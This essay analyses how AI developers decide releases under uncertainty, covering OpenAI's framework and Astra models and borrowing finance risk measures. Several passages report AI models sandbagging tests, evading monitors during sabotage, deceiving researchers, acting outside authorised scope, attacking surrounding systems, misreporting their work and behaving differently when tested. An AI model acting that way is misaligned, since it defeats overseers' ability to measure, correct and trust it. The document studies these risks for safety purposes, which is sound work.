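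OpenAI's framework uses numbers mainly in the first step, where automated tests have preset pass marks that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, and can ask for deeper investigation. It also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Each safeguard is supposed to have its own measure of effectiveness and a threshold to meet, but the framework sets no maximum probability of severe harm. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

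The critical review calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and finds it very unclear how much assurance the misuse safeguards must provide. These criticisms are fair. Two advisers could agree that a safeguard stops 95% of attempts but disagree about whether that is enough, and the framework wouldn't settle it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties, including those under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It sets the threshold for serious harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI reports that it estimates both probability and severity for three of the Code's four systemic risks. It is still developing an approach for the fourth, harmful manipulation, where it expects to rely more on monitoring after release.

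Probabilities have a larger role here than in the older framework, but the published risk tiers are still defined by capabilities, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat, with no maximum acceptable probability of disaster. The company may release the model if the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, with a safety margin. It has to write down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning, which gives later reviewers something to check.

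The safety margin can be a rule that treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless the developer can rule that out. OpenAI has treated models this way even without direct evidence that they had crossed one. It also regards any single attempt to measure a model's capabilities as a lower bound, which matches how Bova and colleagues' estimator behaves.

OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, which its Safety Advisory Group reviews, parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind (2025) also combines critical capability levels with explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it added tracked capability levels in some areas.

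### "Cannot rule out": GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for outside testing.

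The cost–loss rule supports acting on this kind of doubt. Suppose delay and stronger security cost $200 million and would prevent a disaster that would cost $200 billion. These precautions break even if the probability of the disaster is 0.1%. If a Critical model with ordinary safeguards had a 1% chance of causing the disaster, the precautions would break even at a 10% chance that Astra was Critical.

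However, "cannot rule out" doesn't give a probability. No finite test can reduce a probability to zero, so the phrase, read literally, would apply to every model. OpenAI must ignore doubt below some level, and outsiders can't check whether it uses the same level each time. A statement such as "we put the chance that Astra is Critical at 20%, and act above 5%" would also be easier to score against the later finding.

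OpenAI's rules were also incomplete when it needed them. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it still described the revision as future work. By then it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, while some Astra work that met the new controls continued. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether those controls met a Critical standard, which OpenAI judged for itself.

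On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also solved every task on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen those tasks in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

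In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The numbers it gave are better evidence that the safeguards improved than that they are sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and other safeguards, such as classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts, also have to fail. A risk forecast needs the chance that all the safeguards fail together, which the announcement doesn't give.

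OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. By the rule of three, zero attempts in 100 independent tests would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

OpenAI restricted access in its 3 September release rather than granting full access or refusing to release the model. It planned to give advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, then expand access for defensive work. It monitored all of the model's tool use and warned that the system would sometimes stop legitimate work.

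Monitoring was less dependable for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could also deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes evade monitors during sabotage when instructed to do so. OpenAI argued for release on the grounds that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That argument relies partly on evaluations that a model with this ability could distort, although OpenAI saw Astra evade detection mainly when instructed to.

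### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided differently about Astra's successor a few weeks later. It cancelled a release planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes OpenAI's milder explanation, that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done.

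Both accounts concern how the model tended to behave, whereas the framework's High and Critical thresholds concern what a model can do. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra with safeguards even though it had crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it tended to behave. OpenAI has not published a failure rate at which it would have released GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision looks like a matter of judgement.

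OpenAI probably gave up less by withholding the October release than a company would by withholding its only advanced model, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks after the October release would have happened. In cost–loss terms, C was the withheld model's extra value over GPT-6 Astra during those weeks, plus whatever OpenAI lost to competitors. OpenAI couldn't know in September how long a replacement would take, so the short delay doesn't prove that the decision was easy.

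OpenAI has since added decision points before release. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that the same rigour will be hard to achieve for AI.

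OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. This process resembles a staged rollout that begins before anyone outside the company has access, and it suits models that could do damage during development.

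### Fixed thresholds or expected harm?

One argument for fixed thresholds is that whoever makes the decision may be under commercial pressure. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days from its stock market debut. Such pressure can influence many of the inputs to an expected-harm estimate. In the invented example, changing the average loss from $2,000 to $1,400 makes the safeguard no longer worth buying. A manager could argue for the lower figure in good faith, and the test results wouldn't show that it was wrong. A threshold set a year earlier is harder to argue away, and outsiders can understand it without reproducing the calculation.

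Shared thresholds could also keep careful companies from falling as far behind their competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed common capability limits, with companies proving that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each one. OpenAI complains that pausing training hurt its competitive position, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards.

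The proposal also shows how hard it is to choose what to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

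A fixed threshold can also become wrong when circumstances change. The break-even rate of 9.4 per 100,000 is right for 1 million sessions a month. If the product grows to 2 million sessions and the safeguard still costs $150,000, the break-even rate falls to 4.7, and a company that kept the old threshold would accept harm worth preventing. Capability thresholds have the same weakness because they don't account for how many people use a model or what they gain from it.

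Expected-harm estimates handle such changes better, but they can justify a gradual loosening of standards. If a competitor has already released a similar model without safeguards, releasing another adds little harm. If every developer reasons this way, each release can look acceptable while the total risk grows. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in this situation only if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, the company announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

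The two approaches can work together if the estimate comes first. The company in the example could calculate 9.4 before testing, publish the assumptions behind it, and commit to buying the safeguard if the measured rate is higher. It would recalculate only for reasons listed in advance, such as a doubling of use, and someone without a stake in the release would approve the change.

For catastrophic misuse, developers lack an estimate of the risk. Bova and colleagues discuss a proposal to set limits on risk itself, using data about harm, and would like to include it in their model. They use capability thresholds instead because there is too little of that data. A developer without enough data still has to choose a threshold, but it can state the probability of disaster it had in mind so that others can dispute it.

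## Which methods from finance work on evaluation data, and which do not?

Professional investors also have to act on weak evidence. A fund may notice that shares tend to do slightly better than average in the months after a company reports surprisingly high profits. It uses this signal to make a forecast for each share, then uses the forecasts to set its positions (the amounts it buys or sells). A developer similarly uses test results to make a risk forecast, then uses the forecast to make a release decision.

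Richard Grinold, a researcher in investment management, gave a simple rule for turning a signal into a forecast:

forecast extra return = volatility × skill × score

Volatility is how much the share's return typically varies. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the signal is above average. Skill, which investors call the information coefficient, is the correlation between the investor's forecasts and the returns that follow. Suppose a share's return typically varies by 20% a year, the signal is 2 standard deviations above average, and the skill is 0.05. The forecast is then an extra return of 2% (20% × 2 × 0.05). An investor who treated the signal as a perfect predictor, with a skill of 1, would expect 40%.

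The fund then puts more money into shares with high forecasts and less into shares with volatile returns. It doesn't need any particular share to do well, because it holds hundreds.

### Skill and the number of independent bets

In 1989, Grinold published an approximation for how far a small amount of skill can go:

information ratio = information coefficient × √(number of independent bets)

The information ratio is the average extra return divided by its standard deviation, usually over a year. Coin flips show where the square root comes from. On bets with even odds, a correlation of 0.05 means being right 52.5% of the time instead of 50%. The expected number of extra correct bets grows in proportion to the number of bets, but luck grows only with its square root:

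| Independent bets | Expected correct | Correct by luck alone | Standard deviation | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 525 | 500 | 15.8 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

If yearly results follow a bell curve, an information ratio of 1.58 gives about a 94% chance of beating the market in a given year, while a ratio of 0.1 gives about 54%. An investor with four bets would need a skill of 0.79 to match the investor with 1,000.

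The bets have to be independent. The formula for the effective number of signals makes 1,000 bets whose results are correlated at just 0.05 equivalent to about 20 independent bets, which lowers the information ratio from 1.58 to 0.22.

### What counts as a bet for a developer?

The company in the invented example expects a million sessions a month, but they aren't independent bets on the release because they all use the same model. If the forecast of 125 harmful actions is too low because the model recognised the tests, it is too low for all the sessions together. The company can use the sessions to check this forecast very precisely, but they still test only one forecast.

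Forecasting 20 kinds of misbehaviour gives the company more than one independent bet, but probably far fewer than 20. For example, a single difference between the simulated and real environments can cause errors in many of the forecasts at once. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the 20 forecasts would count as about 3 independent ones. Forecasts for four releases of closely related models, with errors correlated at 0.5, would count as 1.6. With 1.6 independent forecasts, even a developer with a skill of 0.3, six times the investor's, would have an information ratio of only about 0.4.

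A full release is also a much larger bet than a share purchase, because it exposes every customer to the same model, whereas a fund can put just a thousandth of its money into a doubtful share. A staged release is the closest a developer can come to taking a small position.

Weak signals are more useful for decisions that a company makes thousands of times. Suppose staff can review 10,000 of the million monthly sessions before any action takes effect. If they choose sessions at random, they will see about 1 of the 125 harmful actions. If a weak monitor picks out sessions where harm is ten times as common as usual, they will see 12 or 13, even though about 99.9% of the sessions it picks contain no harmful action.

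### Methods that transfer

Shrinkage, moving an uncertain estimate towards a more dependable one, works on evaluation data for the same reason it works on shares. Grinold's rule shrinks a forecast towards zero, and partial pooling shrinks each task's estimated failure rate towards the average across tasks.

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, follows the whole path from signal to position, using a language model's opinions about the stock market as the signal. The language model gives a probability for each of four market states, and the method combines these with the belief held before the new evidence:

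new belief ∝ earlier belief × (language model's probability)^η

The symbol ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. With η = 0, the method ignores the language model, and with η = 1 it uses the model's probabilities at full strength. The position is 100% of the fund in a risk-on market (one where investors are willing to take risks), 50% in a neutral one, −50% in a risk-off one and −100% in a crisis, weighted by the probabilities. A negative position is a bet that the market will fall. With invented probabilities, the calculation gives:

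| Market state | Earlier belief | Language model | New belief, η = 0.5 | New belief, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-on | 10% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Neutral | 70% | 15% | 65% | 55% |
| Risk-off | 10% | 30% | 13% | 16% |
| Crisis | 10% | 50% | 17% | 26% |
| Position | 30% | −53% | 14% | −4% |

A developer could shrink its forecasts towards the previous model's failure rates in the same way. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. A forecast halfway between the previous model's rate and the simulated one, on a logarithmic scale, would have been 8 times too low. But the same adjustment would have increased the error in the forecast for lying about tools from less than 5% to almost a factor of 2. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how accurate the simulation usually is, which a developer can estimate only roughly from a few releases.

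Investors also test a trading rule on later data than they used to create it, because a random split would let the rule learn from future prices. Developers should likewise fit a forecasting method to earlier models and test it on later ones. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how much performance falls on later data in a 2016 study of 97 published signals for predicting share returns. Returns were 26% lower after the original researchers' data ended and 58% lower after publication, partly because other investors had started using the signals.

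Trying many rules creates a related problem, backtest overfitting. An investor who tests hundreds of useless strategies on the same historical prices will find some that would have made money. Suppose the company tries 20 unrelated formulas for predicting incident rates on its ten past releases, none of which has any predictive value. The best of the 20 will typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual incident rates. The company should record every formula it tried, correct for how many it tried, and wait to see how the best one does on new releases before trusting it.

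Stress tests transfer well to evaluation data because they don't need a probability. The company could ask what would happen if a faulty update made failures 100 times as common for one day. At 12.5 harmful actions per 100,000 sessions, there would be roughly 420 that day, more than the 300 a month that its staff can repair. The company would learn that it needs a quick way to reverse updates, even if it doesn't know how often such a fault will occur.

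A reverse stress test starts with a disaster and works backwards to what could cause it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, use a version of this test to check a safety limit. At a million sessions a year, a limit of one irreversible catastrophe per 1,000 sessions would allow 1,000 catastrophes a year, so it is less strict than it may look. The paper is preliminary and gives only their views.

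Banks also assign people who did not build a model to look for its faults. According to Nagaraj and Lee, US supervisors expect these validators to have the competence to find problems, an incentive to look for them, and enough influence to get them fixed. An outside evaluator who gets access to a model two days before launch and can't delay the launch has at most the first two.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

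Value at risk is the loss that has only a stated small probability of being exceeded over a stated period. Expected shortfall is the average loss across a stated share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Suppose a product has a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 billion loss this year and a 99.5% chance of causing none. Its 99% value at risk is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. Its 99% expected shortfall is $500 million, because half of the worst 1% of outcomes are $1 billion losses and the other half are no loss.

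Value at risk can also behave strangely when a company adds up its risks. Suppose the company has three such products, and they fail independently:

| | Expected loss | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product | $5 million | $0 | $500 million |
| Three products together | $15 million | $1 billion | $1.01 billion |

Each product has a value at risk of zero, but the chance that at least one will fail is about 1.5%, so the three together have a value at risk of $1 billion. Adding the separate values at risk would give zero. The three together have an expected shortfall below $1.5 billion, the sum of their separate expected shortfalls. It should be below the sum, because the failures rarely occur in the same year.

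In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, an AI agent could make large, irreversible payments. As they strengthened its safeguards, the 99% value at risk fell from about $17,000 to below the $2,500 limit. The expected shortfall stayed above the limit because the remaining catastrophes, though rare, typically cost about $80,000 each.

Expected shortfall is therefore the better measure for severe AI failures, but it requires a good estimate of the tail. In the example with one product, the expected shortfall would be $50 million if the true chance of the loss were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, and $1 billion if it were 1%. No developer has enough experience of such losses to tell these probabilities apart.

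### Papers that apply these measures to AI

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes borrowing data from similar systems because data on AI losses are scarce. For example, an analyst could start with the failure records of older warehouse machines, then add a small probability of extreme failure for an AI-controlled one. This is a sensible starting point if the analyst replaces the borrowed figures once data on the AI-controlled machine are available. Until then, the tail of the loss distribution depends largely on the assumed probability of extreme failure.

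The paper's example is an invented business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Perrier simulated it in two ways, with a copula that links the results of the three stages and with a Markov chain in which the business moves between states such as normal operation and major failure.

| Method | Case | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | No AI | 42.84 | 50.45 |
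| Copula | AI in all three stages | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | No AI | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | AI in all three stages | 166.60 | 210.77 |

In the copula version, a manager who looked only at value at risk would think that AI had made the business safer, although the worst cases had become more expensive. This shows why the choice of measure matters, but it isn't evidence about AI, because the parameters are invented and the two methods disagree about whether AI raises or lowers value at risk. One parameter also seems to be a mistake, because the AI forecaster's rare "extreme" errors average 3.7, less than half the size of its ordinary errors.

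*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) removes the tail of the loss distribution before measuring it. Its example is an attack that corrupts an AI system's data, with assumed ranges for attack frequency, defence strength and loss size. The average annual loss over 1,000 simulations is $55,884. Enríquez then discards the lowest and highest tenths of the results as unstable and takes the 95th percentile of the rest as the "AI value at risk". This comes to $81,589, which is below the 90th percentile of the original results, $87,879.

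The 95th percentile of the remaining results is only the 86th percentile of the full set, so losses exceed this "95%" figure in about 14% of the simulated years instead of 5%. Running more simulations would have fixed the instability without discarding the worst cases.

Dixon proposes a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

uncertainty × (1 + recent change in beliefs) × expected shortfall

Uncertainty runs from 0, when the agent is sure which state it is in, to 1, when it considers every state equally likely. A very confident agent therefore gets a very low score, even if it is wrong. With four states, an agent that is 99.9% sure of one scores about 150 times lower than one that considers all four equally likely, if the other two factors are the same. Dixon acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that a confident but mistaken agent can be very risky, so the formula conflicts with the paper's own reasoning.

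Dixon tested the measure on daily share returns from 2021 to 2025, not on AI evaluation data, and used rules of thumb to decide which state the market had actually been in. The expected shortfall is calculated from the worst 5% of the latest 60 trading days, which is only three days. An AI developer with a handful of serious incidents would have at least as much trouble estimating its tail risk.

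### Splitting expected loss into three factors

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan as

probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes when they stop paying, and loss given default is the share of that amount the bank fails to recover. If a $100,000 loan has a 2% chance of default and the bank would lose 40% of the money in a default, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × $100,000, or $800.

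Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to AI agents:

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

An action's blast radius is how much it can reach, such as the number of customer records. Severity depends on how much of the damage people can undo, which depends on whether they notice it in time. The chance of at least one harmful action grows with the number of steps the agent takes, just as the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of uses.

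The illustrative figures in the paper show how much an attack, such as hidden instructions in a customer's message, could change all three factors:

| Factor | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of financial harm in one step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of financial harm in 12 steps | 4.7% | 91% |
| Share of the harm that people can't undo | 15% | 75% |
| Relative blast radius | 1 | 2.5 |

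Multiplying the last three rows gives about 240 times as much expected harm under attack. Because the factors rise together, a company can't accurately estimate expected loss by multiplying their separate averages. In the paper's simulation, doing so gave $838 per session, while the correct figure was $1,775. Attacks occurred in only 3% of all sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%.

The formula helps the company find ways to reduce harm, such as shortening the agent's unsupervised runs, making its actions easier to undo, or limiting which files it can reach. It is less useful for producing a reliable total. A bank can estimate a 2% default rate from thousands of similar loans, but an AI developer has few serious incidents to learn from, and attackers change their methods to defeat its safeguards. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating the formula's factors the central unsolved problem.

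### Why capital has no close equivalent

Banks set aside money for expected losses and hold capital, a further financial cushion, against unusually large ones. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI risk has no equivalent of capital, for three reasons:

- Capital and bank losses are both measured in money, but a leaked medical record and a broken law have no agreed exchange rate.
- A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever it occurs. Safeguards aren't interchangeable in this way, because spare capacity for reviewing messages can't restore a deleted file.
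- Capital works because money can replace lost money, but nothing can make leaked data secret again.

The argument is strong for deaths and privacy breaches, and weaker for ordinary financial harm. If the assistant pays a false invoice, the company can refund the customer from a reserve, much as a bank would. A developer could cover such losses with something close to capital, including insurance.

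AI risks also lack a market price. A bank that doubts its estimate for a loan can often check the prices of similar bonds, which reflect the forecasts of many people with money at stake, but nobody trades the risk that a particular assistant will leak medical records. The company's figure of $2,000 per harmful action is therefore its own judgement, and it largely determines whether the safeguard is worth buying under the cost–loss rule. Insurance premiums and court awards could provide partial prices, but they would help little with a type of harm that has never occurred.

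### Is prevention the only answer to irreversible harm?

Where a bank would calculate how much capital it needs, Nagaraj and Lee calculate which safeguards an agent needs. They prove that reviewing actions and making them reversible can't keep irreversible harm within an acceptable limit if catastrophes are sufficiently likely and costly. Only prevention can, for example by denying the agent permission to make large payments. When the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%, the 99% expected shortfall is at least

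minimum cost of a catastrophe × chance of a catastrophe/0.01

With a minimum cost of $50,000 and a chance of about 0.59%, this is roughly $29,700, far above the limit of $2,500.

The proof assumes that reviewers can never stop the catastrophic action. If they stop a share q of catastrophes, the minimum shrinks to a fraction 1 − q of its former value, as stated in the paper. A q of 92% would bring it below $2,500. In the paper's simulation, where catastrophes usually cost more than the minimum, q would have to be about 98%.

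Reviewers can stop a catastrophic action, such as a payment, if they have to approve it first, but not if they only read a log of it afterward. The paper treats approval differently in different places. Reviewers can block catastrophic payments in an earlier simulation, but the proof assumes that they can't, and a later medical example counts mandatory human approval as prevention. The paper's practical advice to put a barrier before any irreversible action is sound, but the proof doesn't establish that the barrier has to be technical.

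### Can many customers share one model safely?

An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely burn down together. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the same reasoning fails when thousands of agents use one underlying model, because a bad update or a new attack can affect them all. They write each agent's harm as

harm = shared shock + the agent's own independent harm

As the number of agents grows, their independent harms average out, but the shared shock stays. If a shock of size M has a probability p, and p is no more than 1%, the 99% expected shortfall per agent approaches

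M × p/0.01 + average independent harm

For a shock that costs $1,000 per agent and has a 0.5% chance of occurring, the first term is $500, whether there are a thousand agents or a million.

The proof assumes that the shock affects agents in proportion to their number, so it can't show how often real faults do this. In the paper's simulation, sharing a model removed only part of the benefit of having many agents. The amount needed to cover losses at the 99% level was $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent for 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent for 256 agents that shared a model. The amount per agent was about five times as high with a shared model as with independent agents, but still about two thirds lower than for a single agent. The paper's statement that a group sharing a model earns "essentially no diversification credit" is therefore too strong.

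Using several different models would only partly reduce the shared shock, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents can fail together without sharing a model if they copy one another more when conditions are bad.

### What went wrong with finance's own models

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in 2002 that risk models work worst when banks need them most. Data from calm periods are a poor guide to a crisis because people behave differently during a crisis. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's finance chief said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If market moves followed a bell curve, even one such day would be practically impossible, so the bank's model was wrong about how markets behave under stress.

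AI developers face a faster version of this problem. The loans a bank makes this year usually resemble last year's, but within months a new AI model may have new tools, new users and new ways to fail.

Danielsson also pointed out that using a risk model can change the risk. Suppose a bank holds $400 million of shares. Their 99% daily value at risk is 2.5%, or $10 million, which is the bank's limit. If volatility doubles, the value at risk becomes $20 million and the bank has to sell half the shares. If many banks follow the same rule, their sales push prices down, measured risk rises again, and they have to sell more. Danielsson concluded that a risk model breaks down once regulators rely on it.

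For an AI developer, the main feedback comes from training and attackers. If a developer trains against a published safety test, the score can improve without the model becoming safer in other situations, and attackers look for whatever the test left out. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently. Nagaraj and Lee write that this has no equivalent in banking, but banks have behaved differently under inspection too. In 2008, Lehman Brothers temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet before reporting dates. Supervisors can check at other times, and AI evaluators can monitor real use. But an AI model could, in principle, react to clues in a single message, which makes a surprise inspection harder to arrange.

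The closest precedent for modelling AI failures is operational risk, which covers losses from failed systems, staff errors and fraud. From the mid-2000s, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against it. The capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability, so losses should exceed it only about once in 1,000 years. Banks generally needed at least five years of their own loss data, which they supplemented with other banks' losses and expert judgement.

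Five years of data have a 99.5% chance of containing no year that bad, so the banks had to extrapolate. Suppose a bank knows that it has a 10% chance each year of losing more than $10 million. It assumes that the chance of losing more than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α, a common choice for large losses:

| Assumed α | Loss at the 99.9% level |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion |
| 1.5 | $215 million |
| 2 | $100 million |

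The choice of α changes the answer tenfold, but a few years of losses are not enough to determine which value is right. Extreme-value forecasts of a model's riskiest outputs also depend on the shape of the tail beyond the observed data, but researchers can at least check those forecasts on larger sets of queries.

In 2016, the Committee proposed withdrawing banks' own operational-risk models, and it finalised the decision in December 2017. It found that the models were too complex and that banks' different methods made their results hard to compare. It replaced the models with a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income. AI developers would have less data than the banks did and the same commercial interest in a low estimate, so regulators have good reason to be wary of letting them calculate their own probability of disaster.

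### The case for keeping risk models

The Basel Committee abandoned risk models for some uses, but their defenders can point out that it still lets banks use their own models for trading losses and many types of loans, within limits. For trading losses, it responded to the criticism by changing the measure from 99% value at risk to 97.5% expected shortfall.

Trading risk differs from operational risk largely because banks can check their trading forecasts much more often. A bank can compare its daily value at risk with actual losses on about 250 trading days a year. If the model is right, losses should exceed the 99% figure on 2 or 3 of those days, with an 11% chance of 5 or more. If the true daily probability is 3% instead of 1%, the chance of 5 or more rises to 87%, so supervisors will probably notice the error within a year. An annual limit for operational risk can be checked only once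 a year. If the chance of exceeding it is supposed to be 0.1% a year but is really 3%, the bank still has an 86% chance of staying within the limit for five years in a row.

By this standard, forecasts of common chatbot failures resemble forecasts of trading risk in that a developer can measure the outcome within weeks. Forecasts of AI catastrophes are more like forecasts of operational risk, but with even fewer past losses to learn from.

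Another defence of value at risk is that an imperfect number is better than none. Philippe Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on the measure, argued in 1997 that it made banks look at their risks consistently. Nassim Taleb, then an options trader, replied that misleading information is worse than no information. He compared it to giving a pilot a faulty altimeter, since a pilot with no altimeter would at least look out of the window.

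Taleb's objection is strongest when people take more risk because they trust a single figure, and weaker when the company reports a range and can still choose a cautious option. An expected shortfall reported as "$50 million to $1 billion, depending on a probability we can't measure" would probably not make anyone overconfident, and it could still justify a $5 million safeguard that removes most of the risk.

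The simpler rules that replace models also have drawbacks. The European Union and the United Kingdom left banks' past losses out of the new operational-risk formula. Two banks with the same income can therefore face the same requirement even if one has had ten times the losses of the other. A bank gains nothing under the formula by improving its controls. A regulator that set safety requirements for AI developers by revenue or computing power alone would create the same problem.
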